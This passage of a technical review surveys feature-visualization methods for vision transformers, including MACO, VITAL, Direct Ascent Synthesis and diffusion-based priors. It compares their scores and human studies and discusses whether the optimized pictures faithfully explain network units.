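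MACO also works on internal channels, and the researchers show pictures for several blocks of FlexiViT, a vision transformer that accepts different patch sizes. They also use MACO to reconstruct an image from its activations in a vision transformer's penultimate layer. However, the numerical comparisons cover only class logits.

### How MACO compares with the Fourier method

Fel and colleagues scored 500 pictures per method and network, each optimized for one ImageNet class, on three measures. The first, which they call plausibility, is the distance between a picture and real images of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. The second is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the optimized pictures as a group with real images, using features from another classifier. Lower is better for both. The third is how often each of six other classifiers recognized the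 intended class.

| Network (MACO / Fourier) | Plausibility distance | FID | Recognition, average of six classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 1097 / 1817 | 241.68 / 257.81 | 64% / 40% |
| FlexiViT | 1473 / 1815 | 230.68 / 250.25 | 81% / 40% |
| ResNet50V2 | 1248 / 1837 | 312.66 / 318.15 | 91% / 38% |

For ViT, MACO reduced the plausibility distance by 40% but the FID by only 6%. ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, recognized 84% of the MACO pictures made from ViT and 55% of the Fourier pictures. For the older VGG16, the figures were 50% and 30%. Recognition by other classifiers is probably the most informative of the three scores, because the other two measure resemblance to real images, and MACO takes its magnitudes from real images. By this score, MACO helped least on ViT. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer later found in *VITAL* (2025) that both methods gave repetitive patterns on larger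 vision transformers.

### The ablation

Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one after another on FlexiViT to find out which ones matter. The plausibility distances in this table are on a different scale from those above, so they can only be compared with each other.

| Version | Plausibility distance | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.68 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
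| also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Within each method, the less plausible pictures reached much higher logits. Removing crops and noise more than doubled MACO's logit, although every picture still had the spectrum of an average photograph. That spectrum includes some fine detail, which the optimization can apparently arrange into patterns that raise the logit without looking like anything.

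The trade-off does not hold between the methods, because the complete MACO beats the complete Fourier method on both plausibility and logit.

The ablation rows without alterations come closest to testing the spectral diagnosis. In these rows, fixing the magnitudes gave a slightly better plausibility distance than the bare Fourier method (707.3 against 735.9) but a slightly worse FID (324.5 against 312.5). It should have helped much more if excess high frequencies were the whole problem. The fixed spectrum seems to help mainly in combination with alterations. Fel and colleagues conclude that MACO benefits more from alterations than the Fourier method does, but MACO used crops and noise, while the Fourier method used the ten transformations of the Lucid library. The ablation has no Fourier run with MACO's crops and noise, so part of MACO's advantage may come from a better choice of alterations.

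### Natural is not the same as faithful

Fel and colleagues warn that a realistic picture does not necessarily explain the network well. They suggest that some of what a network has learned, such as *spurious features* (which it relies on although they have nothing to do with the class), may be visible only in pictures that depart from the spectrum of natural images. Such pictures would get worse scores for plausibility and FID.

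Suppose a unit responds to a fine, regular mesh. The most informative picture would put most of its energy into a few high frequencies, but MACO gives those frequencies no more energy than they have in an average photograph. The mesh may still appear, but it will be faint or share the picture with content that only fills the rest of the spectrum.

The lower logits of the plausible pictures are ambiguous for the same reason. The constraint and the alterations may have removed adversarial noise, as intended, or something that the unit also responds to on real images.

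### Do the pictures help people?

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the visualizations help people predict what a network will do. Each participant saw two copies of a photograph, with a square covering a different part of each, and chose the copy they thought would activate a given class output more. In one copy, the researchers placed the square where it reduced the activation most. In the other, the square covered a different object or another part of the same object. They had first tried a placement from an earlier study, but the second square often landed on the background, and participants who saw no visualizations were still right 83% of the time.

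The main study had 174 participants, not counting 17 who were excluded for doing significantly worse than chance. They were randomly divided into four groups. One saw Fourier pictures of the class, one saw MACO pictures with the transparency map, one saw MACO pictures without it, and a control group saw no pictures. Everyone answered 57 questions, covering 19 classes for each of VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT.

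Compared with the control group, the odds of a correct answer were about 2.0 times as high with MACO and the transparency map, and about 2.5 times as high with MACO alone. The two MACO groups did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence here that the map helps. Both did significantly better than the Fourier group, which did not differ significantly from the control group. Fourier pictures may still help, since the reported differences imply odds about 1.3 times those of the control group, and a benefit of that size would be hard to detect in this study.

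ViT was the hardest network to predict. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.6 times as high for ResNet50 and 1.4 times as high for VGG16 as for ViT. This comparison includes the control group, who saw no pictures, so part of the difficulty may be that people cannot easily guess how a vision transformer reacts to a partly covered photograph, whatever pictures they see. The study also doesn't establish how much MACO helps on ViT, because the researchers reported a statistical model that gives only the average benefit over all three networks. A more complex model that let the benefit differ between networks fitted the data about as well.

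### Which part of the network is to blame?

The Fourier method also fails on ResNet50V2, which has no attention, so attention cannot be the whole cause. Other classifiers recognized ResNet50V2's Fourier pictures about as rarely as ViT's (38% and 40%), and the plausibility distances were nearly equal. But the published spectrum is only for a vision transformer, so the two networks may fail for different reasons.

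Fel and colleagues prefer depth as the explanation. It fits the four networks they mention, but ResNet50V2 and ViT also have skip connections, which add each block's input to its output, while LeNet and VGG do not. Isolating the effect of depth would require networks that differ in nothing else.

For convolutional networks, there is good evidence that downsampling puts high frequencies into the gradient. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) followed the gradient back through a ResNet50 and found that its high-frequency share jumped at every max-pooling layer. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so it sends the gradient back to a single position. The jump also occurred in an untrained network, and it was much smaller when they averaged the values instead. They found a similar pattern in VGG16. But VGG is one of the networks whose optimized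 pictures had no excess of high frequencies, so high frequencies in the gradient are evidently not enough to spoil the picture.

Muzellec and colleagues also removed high frequencies from the gradient to improve maps of which pixels matter for a decision. This helped less on ViT than on convolutional networks. They suspect that "a different phenomenon" may be at work in transformers, but leave that for others to investigate.

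A vision transformer has no max-pooling, but it downsamples once, at the start. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes the patch embedding as a convolution whose P × P filters move P pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), which is about convolutional networks and does not test a vision transformer, works through what is in effect the smallest case, a 2 × 2 filter that moves two pixels at a time and has three weights of 1 and one of −1. If the gradient is the same at every output, the pixels under the −1 receive a gradient of −1 and all others receive 1, which makes a regular pattern across the image. By the same logic, a model with 16-pixel patches could produce a pattern that repeats every 16 pixels. Random shifts should weaken such a pattern, because the patches then fall on different parts of the picture at each step.

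The patch embedding alone is also unlikely to explain the failure. In ViT-B/16, the feed-forward neurons gave readable pictures and the keys did not, even though the gradients for both pass through the same patch embedding.

The other possible explanation is the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence a unit. Ghiasi and colleagues note that attention makes this the whole image even in the first layer. Optimization could therefore raise even an early unit's activation through small contributions from across the image. But for class logits this hardly distinguishes the architectures, since the output of a deep convolutional network also depends on the whole image. The patch maps had also shown that units in a vision transformer respond mostly to local content until the last layer.

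### Networks that need little fine detail

Ghiasi and colleagues found that filtering out fine detail hurt ResNets badly and vision transformers much less. This makes it more puzzling that images optimized for vision transformers contain an excess of fine detail.

But the test removes detail from photographs, whereas feature visualization adds it. A network that does not need fine detail can still react when the right kind is added. Shao and colleagues tested added detail directly by computing adversarial changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then keeping only the low or only the high frequencies of each change.

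| Accuracy | Unchanged images | Low frequencies added | High frequencies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 55.8% | 33.4% |
| ResNet50 (32x4d) | 77.6% | 59.0% | 3.3% |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0% | 79.0% | 7.3% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8% | 60.0% | 6.7% |

The vision transformer was far less sensitive to high frequencies than the ResNet, but it still lost more than half of its accuracy. The transformer became more sensitive when its input came from a convolutional network. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but was almost as sensitive as the ResNet, so patches alone do not determine how sensitive a network is to high frequencies.

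The number of high frequencies probably matters as well. In this experiment, the high band had 192 × 192 coefficients, 36 times as many as the low band's 32 × 32. Even if each high-frequency wave has little effect on a vision transformer, optimization can combine the effects of tens of thousands of them.

The optimizer may make this worse. With Adam, a fine wave with a weak but consistent effect grows about as fast as one with a strong effect, so a vision transformer's low sensitivity to fine detail would do little to keep that detail out of the image. This conjecture would reconcile the two findings. One could test it by running the Fourier method on the same vision transformer with Adam and with plain gradient ascent, and comparing the spectra at equal activation.

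## Matching real activations and optimizing at several resolutions (2025–2026)

MACO gives every picture the spectrum of an average photograph, but an image of clouds can have that spectrum too. To make the picture resemble real images more closely, VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues introduced in 2025, adjusts it until its activations in several layers have about the same distribution as those of a set of real images. This objective replaces maximizing the unit's activation.

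The main aim was to reduce repetition. Maximizing an activation favors pictures with as many eyes or wings as will fit. In a photograph of a dog, only a few places strongly activate a channel that detects eyes, so a picture covered in eyes doesn't match the distribution of activations in real photographs.

### Sort-matching on four numbers

Take one channel in one layer, and suppose it has only four positions. The picture under optimization produces the activations

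z = (3, 0, 9, 1)

and two reference images produce (2, 5, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 7, 3). VITAL sorts each reference list, which gives (0, 1, 2, 5) and (0, 3, 4, 7), and averages the lists rank by rank to get (0, 2, 3, 6). It then assigns these averages to positions according to the order of the picture's own activations. The smallest entry of z is in the second position, so the target there is 0. The next smallest is the 1 in the fourth position, which gets the target 2. The 3 gets 3 and the 9 gets 6, so the full target is (3, 0, 6, 2). The loss is the mean squared difference:

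[(3 − 3)² + (0 − 0)² + (9 − 6)² + (1 − 2)²] / 4 = 2.5

Gradient descent now lowers the 9 and raises the 1, whereas maximizing this channel would raise the 9 further. Each step treats the target as a fixed list, so backpropagation does not pass through the sorting.

The actual loss sums such terms over all channels in five layers, which for a vision transformer are the patch embedding and four of the later blocks. VITAL also shifts the picture at random and uses weak penalties on total variation and the squared norm. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate a class picture, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO.

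Sorting discards position, so the loss does not copy the layout of any photograph, but it also does little to constrain how the parts of an object fit together. Görgün and colleagues blame the loss for the unrealistic structure of some pictures, such as those of a Persian cat and a husky. Averaging can also set a target that no reference image produces. If one image gives (0, 0, 0, 8) and another gives (0, 0, 0, 0), the target is (0, 0, 0, 4).

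### Choosing and weighting the references

To visualize a class, VITAL uses 50 random training photographs with that label. For a unit inside the network, it cuts the training photographs into patches, ranks the patches by how strongly they activate the unit on average, and keeps the top 50, with at most one from each photograph. If the unit responds to unrelated things, VITAL can group the patches first and make one picture per group. For one channel of ResNet50, this gave separate pictures of a burrito and a dog's body.

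A patch that activates an ear detector may also contain grass, and plain matching would reproduce the grass. VITAL therefore uses *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which passes the unit's activation back through the layers and gives each earlier activation a share, called its relevance, according to its contribution. In a linear unit, an input a with weight w contributes aw. VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance and matches the products. If the grass channel has an activation of 6 but a relevance of 0, its product is 0, so the loss no longer rewards reproducing the grass.

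Görgün and colleagues used this weighting for inner units and showed the results on ResNet50. For vision transformers, they visualized only classes and matched unweighted activations. They left a version of relevance propagation designed for transformers to future work.

### Results on two large vision transformers

The table covers ViT-L-16 and ViT-L-32, large vision transformers with patches of 16 and 32 pixels. The first score for each is how often the network assigned the intended class to the pictures. The second is how often a CLIP model chose the right one of the 1,000 class names, without training on these classes.

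| | ViT-L-16, own label | ViT-L-16, CLIP | ViT-L-32, own label | ViT-L-32, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.80% | 68.17% | 89.60% | 55.97% |
| MACO | 44.33% | 3.93% | 24.87% | 17.53% |
| Fourier | 25.30% | 1.67% | 17.03% | 10.30% |
| Real photographs | – | 64.78% | – | 65.83% |

On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognized VITAL's pictures more often than it recognized real photographs that the network had classified correctly. VITAL did less well on ViT-L-32, where some classes, such as the scorpion and the water snake, were hard to make out.

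A network misclassifies most of the pictures that maximize its own class logit because other logits can rise even more. For example, ResNet50 classified MACO's Maltese dog as a silky terrier, with coral reef in second place. Plug-In Inversion maximizes the probability instead, and ViT-L-32 classified all of the resulting pictures correctly. CLIP recognized 38.47% of them, more than twice the share it recognized of MACO's pictures.

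The comparison also fills a gap in MACO's ablation, which had no Fourier run with MACO's crops and noise. Görgün and colleagues gave the Fourier method the same settings as MACO, and MACO still scored higher on both transformers, so part of its advantage seems to come from the fixed magnitudes.

The FID values in this study are not comparable with those that Fel and colleagues published for MACO, because FID depends on the network that supplies the features. For ViT-L-32, MACO's images had an FID of 2,319 with the transformer's own features and 281 with ResNet50's. VITAL's images had FIDs of 147 and 174, respectively. MACO's FID was therefore almost 16 times VITAL's with features from the network that VITAL had matched, but only 1.6 times VITAL's with features from ResNet50.

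### Two studies with people

In the larger study, 58 participants did three tasks. They rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture fitted a class name, rated how well a picture of an inner unit fitted images that strongly activate the unit, and described a picture in their own words. VITAL did best on all three. In the third task, the researchers used a text model to measure how similar each description was to the class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'.

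The second task favours VITAL because it measures how much a picture resembles the kind of image VITAL used as a reference. The third is fairer, but it measures whether people can name the class, so a photograph of the class would score very well. The first and third tasks also included DeepInversion, which does not work on vision transformers, so those pictures must have come from a convolutional network.

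A smaller study used the covered-photograph task from the MACO paper, in which people predict which of two copies activates a unit more. This comes closer to testing whether the picture explains the unit. The 42 participants saw pictures for 4 classes and 9 inner units of ResNet50. For the inner units, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method. Görgün and colleagues report no control group without pictures, and people can do quite well on tasks like this without them.

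### The unit or the reference photographs?

If most photographs of huskies contain snow, VITAL's visualization of a husky will probably contain snow too, whether or not snow affects the husky logit, which reintroduces the ambiguity of dataset search.

For class pictures, VITAL uses the label to select photographs, and its loss compares activations in layers before the class output, so the loss doesn't depend on the weights that compute the class logit. Replacing the husky logit's weights with random numbers would change what the unit responds to, but VITAL would still produce the same husky. The picture therefore shows what husky photographs have in common, as represented in the network's layers, but gives no information about the husky unit itself.

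The scores do little to answer this question. FID measures resemblance to real images, which is what VITAL optimizes. The network's own label is also a weak test, because an image whose late activations nearly match those of husky photographs will usually get the same label.

Görgün and colleagues propose relevance weighting as the remedy for irrelevant features. For the class "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted picture kept the cap and the spore colour but lost the stem seen in the ordinary class picture, apparently because the classifier hardly used it. They describe this as a trade-off between a readable picture and one that is faithful to the model.

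Another VITAL experiment, also on ResNet50, tested how much the references matter. Adding 5, 10 and 20 images from other classes to the references reduced CLIP's recognition rate from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3% respectively. According to the paper, VITAL remained much more stable than earlier methods. But the network was the same in every run, so the decline measures how much the pictures depend on the references. ResNet50 itself still labelled at least 99.8% of the pictures correctly, so its accuracy didn't reveal this decline.

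The best evidence for VITAL comes from 90 inner units of ResNet50. Görgün and colleagues compared each unit's response to the optimized pictures with its response to the 50 photographs that activated it most. VITAL's picture produced the higher response in about 56% of these comparisons, the Fourier picture in 31% and MACO's in 26%. VITAL's pictures activated the units more than those of methods designed to maximize activation, so something in them drives the units, though other parts may be there only because the references contained them.

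An experiment could test whether a feature in a VITAL picture comes from the reference images or from what the unit has learned. Researchers could keep the references fixed and train two vision transformers on huskies that always appear in snow. Snow would be absent from the first network's other classes, so that it helps to identify a husky, and just as common in the second network's other classes, so that it doesn't. They would then run VITAL on both networks with the same husky photographs. Snow that appears in both pictures would come from the references, while snow that appears only in the first would reflect what the unit has learned. Plain matching would probably produce snow in both, because the second network's intermediate layers would still respond to it. The experiment would be most useful for testing whether relevance weighting keeps snow out of the second picture.

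### A picture as a sum of resolutions

Another method from 2025 needs no reference photographs. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, write the picture as a sum of smaller pictures:

x = ½ + ½ tanh( Σᵣ enlarge(Pᵣ) )

Each Pᵣ is r × r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. The function "enlarge" scales each one to 224 × 224, and tanh keeps the final pixel values between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components together.

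A row of four pixels shows why this favours broad shapes. Let the components have 4, 2 and 1 pixels, let "enlarge" copy pixels, and ignore the tanh. A coarse pixel controls several final pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs. The table shows how far each component moves the final pixels in one step of plain gradient ascent, as a multiple of the step size.

| Slope at the four pixels | 4-pixel component | 2-pixel component | 1-pixel component | Total |
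|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The overall brightness changes seven times as much as the finest pattern, even though the slopes are equally large. The sum can still represent any image, because the finest component could do so by itself. Like the Fourier weights of 2017, the sum is a form of preconditioning. Fort and Whitaker say they have no complete theory of why it prevents adversarial noise so effectively.

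They report that power in a generated image falls roughly as 1/f², where f is spatial frequency, as it does in natural images. This spectrum results from the optimization, whereas MACO imposes it.

Several differences might explain why the method works on vision transformers when the Fourier parameterization did not. The search takes only 100 steps, and each step averages over 32 copies with shifts of up to 56 pixels and strong noise. It also uses plain gradient steps instead of Adam. In the small example, Adam would cut the ratio from 7 to 1 down to 3 to 1. The method's success without Adam fits the conjecture that Adam lets fine detail catch up, but too much else differs for this to be a test. The published ablation consists of three pictures. Raw pixels gave adversarial patterns, random alterations and several models gave some structure, and the full method gave a coherent scene.

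Direct Ascent Synthesis does not visualize internal units. It maximizes

cos(f(x), u)

where f(x) is CLIP's embedding of the picture and u is the embedding of a text or of another image. Fort and Whitaker averaged the gradients of three CLIP models, all with the ViT-B/32 architecture. The result shows what these models accept as a match for "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", for example. The same sum of components could in principle serve to visualize a feed-forward neuron, but they leave intermediate layers to future work.

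Fort and Whitaker also steered the pictures deliberately. They wanted attractive images, so they often gave the prompt "Optical Character Recognition" a negative weight to keep the requested content from being spelled out in the picture, as otherwise tends to happen with CLIP. The extra prompt hides the fact that written words raise CLIP's score, which would be a finding for someone studying the model.

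One model was enough to get good pictures, but some CLIP models were "particularly bad at being turned into generators", for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker do not name these models. They found that models other than vision transformers worked about as well, so architecture alone is unlikely to explain the failures.

Zhu and Cangelosi used the Fourier parameterization to visualize class logits of ViT-B/16. Their ladybug image showed the red and black pattern, but the transformer's images were more diffuse than those from convolutional networks and had no clear boundaries. They attribute this to global attention. Direct Ascent Synthesis produces well-composed scenes from other vision transformers, so attention does not make diffuse images inevitable, although CLIP's different training may also help.

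### Diffusion models as priors

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Researchers have begun to use these models as priors for feature visualization, as they did with generator networks in 2016, and the images look far more realistic. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) proposes a "Diffusion Steering Lens" for vision transformers, but most of the experiments below are on other networks.

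*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for words instead of pixels. A language model fills in the blanks of a prompt, Stable Diffusion generates an image from it, and the classifier's response to the image guides the next choice of words. Another model then captions the images and writes a report on the classifier's biases. One supplementary comparison of such reports covers a vision transformer and three convolutional networks.

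Their ablation indicates how much the diffusion model contributes. It covers 30 ImageNet classes, half with labels for *core features*, which belong to the object, and half with labels for spurious ones. For the core half, a prompt with only the class name already scored 86.4 out of 100 for activating the class, and the optimized prompt scored 87.9. Stable Diffusion can generate these objects from their names, so it can activate the class without help from the classifier. For the spurious half, the optimized words raised the score from 43.1 to 63.0, which suggests that they captured something specific to the classifier. Scores varied widely between classes in both halves.

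Carnemolla and colleagues also started the search with misleading words, such as "lion" for the class tiger, and found that it still recovered features of the right class. The search can therefore correct a bad start, but this test doesn't reveal which details of the final picture matter to the classifier, because Stable Diffusion fills in everything the words leave open.

Two other methods use diffusion models. Vis-Lens (Zhao and Wang, 2026, *Structured Visual Landscape*) combines one with an autoencoder and changes the autoencoder's codes directly, without a separate search for each picture. Zhao and Wang applied it to artificial networks and to brain scans of the human visual cortex. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) studies the diffusion model itself. The search starts from an image already steered towards the feature, so some of what the final picture shows may have been there from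 the start.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, do without words. At each step of the denoising, they estimate the finished image, compute how strongly it activates the chosen latent, and nudge the image along the gradient. The method aims to draw images with probability

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βs(x))

where p(x) is how probable the diffusion model finds the image, s(x) is the latent's activation, and β sets the strength of the nudge. The logarithm of the right-hand side is log p(x) + βs(x), which is the original objective of feature visualization with −log p(x) as the regularizer. But the method draws samples from this distribution instead of looking for its peak, so it returns varied and fairly typical images instead of one extreme case.

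Zhou and colleagues tested it on 100 latents from a convolutional network and tuned each method to reach about the same activation. Four people, who did not know which method had made the images, rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept. Its images averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO. The similar activations make this comparison fairer than most, but images can clearly show a concept that the latent does not represent.

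The formula also shows how the prior can hide which images activate a latent most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fine mesh activates the latent by 5 more than an ordinary photograph does but is 1,000 times less probable under the diffusion model. When β is 1, the activation term favours the mesh by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, so the photograph is still about seven times as likely. When β is 2, the factor is about 22,000, so the mesh is about 22 times as likely. Zhou and colleagues caution that a prior based on natural images may miss evidence that the model uses but that does not look natural.

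## Optimized images compared with real ones (2020–2026)

In three studies, researchers at the University of Tübingen and their collaborators tested whether optimized images help people predict a unit's behaviour better than strongly activating photographs do. Optimized images did worse than photographs in two of the studies and about equally well in the other. Olah and colleagues had argued in 2017 that optimization separates causes from what merely accompanies them, which implies that optimized images should do better. Only the third study included vision transformers, and it tested them with photographs alone.

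### Predicting which photograph a channel prefers

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested people on channels of GoogLeNet. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a channel and nine that activate it least. The images were either all optimized with the 2017 method or all real. The participant then chose which of two new photographs activates the channel more. The two photographs came from the top and bottom of the channel's activation range, which made the task as easy as possible.

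Ten people took part in the first experiment and 23 in the second, which also varied the number of images. Guessing would give 50%.

| Images shown | Accuracy with optimized images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| One strongest image, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

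In the first experiment, people who saw no images performed close to chance, so the optimized images helped. But with photographs, participants were also more confident and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Experience with convolutional networks made no significant difference. Neither did replacing randomly chosen channels with ones that Olah and colleagues had picked as easy to read.

The photographs' advantage may have little to do with understanding the channel. Suppose the photographs that most strongly activate a husky detector all contain snow, and so does the correct choice between the two new photographs. A participant can then answer correctly by matching the snow, even if snow has no effect on the channel. Borowski and colleagues consider a similar objection and reply that interpretability is mainly about how units behave on natural inputs. That is fair if the goal is to predict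 responses to ordinary photographs, but it leaves open whether optimized images are better for identifying what causes a channel to respond.

### Covering part of a photograph

The second study, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), directly tested whether participants could tell what causes a channel to activate. It introduced the covered-photograph task that the MACO and VITAL studies later adapted. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each partly covered by a 90 × 90 pixel square. In one copy, the square was placed where it reduced a GoogLeNet channel's activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy that they thought activated the channel more. Both copies show the same scene, so matching snow with snow no longer helps.

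The researchers divided 250 crowdworkers equally among five conditions. Participants were right 67% of the time with nine optimized images and 60% of the time with no images. They were right 66% to 67% of the time in the other three conditions, which used nine photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch.

Photographs had therefore lost their advantage over optimized images, and neither kind now helped viewers more than the other. The blurred photographs helped no more than ordinary ones, even though they point the viewer to the part that matters, which is what optimization is supposed to do.

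The task may have been too hard to reveal much of a difference. Two of the researchers took the test and beat the crowdworkers by only 1 to 6 percentage points. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible would have been correct 63% of the time. Accuracy tended to rise when the two squares differed more in their effect on the channel, so in many trials the difference was probably too small for any set of images to make clear. The margins of error were about 4 points, so the results rule out a large advantage for optimized images on this task, but not a small one.

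### What the third study found for vision transformers

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the first task and asked whether larger networks or larger training sets make units easier to understand. They tested seven convolutional networks and two vision transformers, ViT-B and a CLIP-trained ViT-B. They drew 84 units at random from each network and collected answers from 30 people per unit. In the transformers, they used only feed-forward neurons, following Ghiasi and colleagues.

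With photographs, accuracy was around 80% for every network. ViT-B did somewhat worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, but most differences between networks were not significant. The comparison between architectures is also imperfect because the researchers took units from only the last layers of each block in GoogLeNet, but from many kinds of layer in most other convolutional networks. People can probably predict a vision transformer's neurons from photographs about as well as they can predict convolutional channels.

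In the CLIP-trained transformer, neurons in later layers were clearly easier to predict than those in earlier ones. The correlation with depth was much smaller in the transformer trained only on ImageNet.

Zimmermann and colleagues report that optimized images are less helpful than photographs "for all models", but they made optimized images only for the seven convolutional networks, not for the transformers. The 2017 method gave incoherent pictures for transformers. The method of Ghiasi and colleagues adds strong random noise during the search, and Zimmermann and colleagues objected that this was "effectively performing a random search". When they removed or reduced the noise, the pictures became unintelligible again.

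The noise only smooths the objective, and the search still follows the network's gradients, so "random search" seems too strong a description. The pictures do depend on this step, though. At its initial strength, the noise nearly drowns out the picture, and the early gradients come from inputs quite unlike anything in the training data.

MACO, which appeared the same year, uses much weaker noise, so its images could have provided the missing comparison with photographs. But its human study, which included a vision transformer, had no group that saw photographs.

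Zimmermann and colleagues also made the questions harder for two convolutional networks. They replaced the most activating photograph in each question with one from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and the least activating photograph with a similarly less extreme one. Accuracy dropped sharply when people had studied photographs, and fell almost to chance when they had studied optimized images. People who study either kind of image apparently learn much more about a unit's extremes than about its ordinary behaviour. Nobody in these studies tried the harder questions on a transformer.

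### Changing the picture while the unit stays the same

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit's behaviour at peak activation need not resemble its behaviour on photographs, by building networks in which the two are unrelated.

Their first construction starts from two class outputs of GoogLeNet, F for feathers and D for donuts. They trained a classifier E that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from any stage of feature visualization. This is easy because the search starts from noise and never produces anything that could pass for a photograph. A few extra units then combine the three. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to

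B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

With k = 100, a photograph of a feather with feather output F = 12 and donut output D = 2 gives E = 1, so B = 0, C = 12 and A = 12. A noise image with F = 3 and D = 2 gives E = 0, so B = 2, C = 0 and A = 2. On photographs, A equals F. During feature visualization, the gradient flows only through D, so the optimized image shows a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues did this for the whole last layer, so that each output's optimized image showed a different class. GoogLeNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E occasionally misclassified a photograph. They could also make the optimized images show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a filter of their own.

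The second construction needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does. The researchers therefore added a term to each unit in one layer of ResNet-50 that is zero for all natural images and takes effect only when the activation exceeds the range they produce. Once optimization pushes the activation past that range, the added term determines the image. Optimizing each of the layer's 512 units then produced nearly the same image, while the network's accuracy did not change.

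Neither trick depends on convolution. A vision transformer's feed-forward neurons could form a similar gate, because GELU is almost zero for very negative inputs. The paper also proves that feature visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. The proof does not depend on which layers compute the function, so it applies to a transformer about which nothing else is known.

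The proof only rules out a guarantee that feature visualization is reliable, and ordinary networks have no hidden donut circuit. Geirhos and colleagues also tested unmanipulated networks. They measured how similarly a network's layers respond to two images, which were either photographs of the same class, photographs of different classes, or a photograph and an optimized image. They found that the network processes optimized images largely along different paths from photographs, and concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

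Even a good visualization should produce somewhat different activations from a photograph. For example, an image that isolates a beak should not activate the units for feathers and sky that a photograph of a bird activates. It would be more worrying if the image activated the beak detector without the curves and textures that the network uses to recognize beaks in photographs. The proof can't determine whether this happens in a given vision transformer, so it has to be measured.

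Photographs have an advantage here because neither construction changes how the units rank natural images. Someone who looked at the top-ranked photographs would still see feathers.

### When the active patch is not the cause

Photographs can also mislead researchers about what a unit in a vision transformer responds to. Researchers often look at the patches where the unit is most active, but attention mixes information between patches, so the cause of that activity can be elsewhere in the photograph.

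Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of a large CLIP-trained vision transformer and looked for latents whose most active patches were scattered across the image. One of these, which they call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor in a photograph of a person with spilled pills. Nobody could tell what the latent represents from the floor or from a list of similar patches.

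Their method, CaFE, divides the latent's activation at that patch among all the input patches. Like VITAL, it uses layer-wise relevance propagation, but in a version adapted to attention, working back through the autoencoder's encoder and then the transformer. For "Despair", it attributed the activation to the pills. According to Han and colleagues, this latent fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face.

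Another of their examples is a "roaring face" latent. CaFE attributes its activation to the eyes and nose as well as the open mouth, and Han and colleagues conclude that the latent requires the eyes and nose. A viewer might well label it "open mouth" instead, because the mouth is the most conspicuous part of a roaring face. A close-up showing only an open mouth would help distinguish the two labels, since it should activate an open-mouth detector but not a roaring-face detector. Attribution alone doesn't quite establish the "roaring face" label, because it shows only that the eyes and nose contributed in a particular photograph. Testing whether the latent needs them would require covering them.

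Han and colleagues ran a general test of this kind. They started from a blank image, inserted patches of the original photograph in order of importance, and recorded how quickly the latent's activation returned. The activation returned faster when they used CaFE's order than when they inserted the most active patches first. Even latents that fire in the right place benefited a little. However, the test relies on mostly blank images, which are also unlike anything the network saw in training.

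The researchers inspected the first 100 latents in each layer and marked those whose active patches did not match the patches that caused the activation. Such latents were rare before layer 9, and all the early cases involved the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, near the end of the network, where the mismatched latents represented abstract or composite things such as "three" or "knight in armour". So even in that layer, the active patch was a reasonable guide for most latents, in the researchers' judgement. This agrees with Ghiasi and colleagues, whose patch maps matched the content of the image until the last layer.

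### Latents that need a closer view

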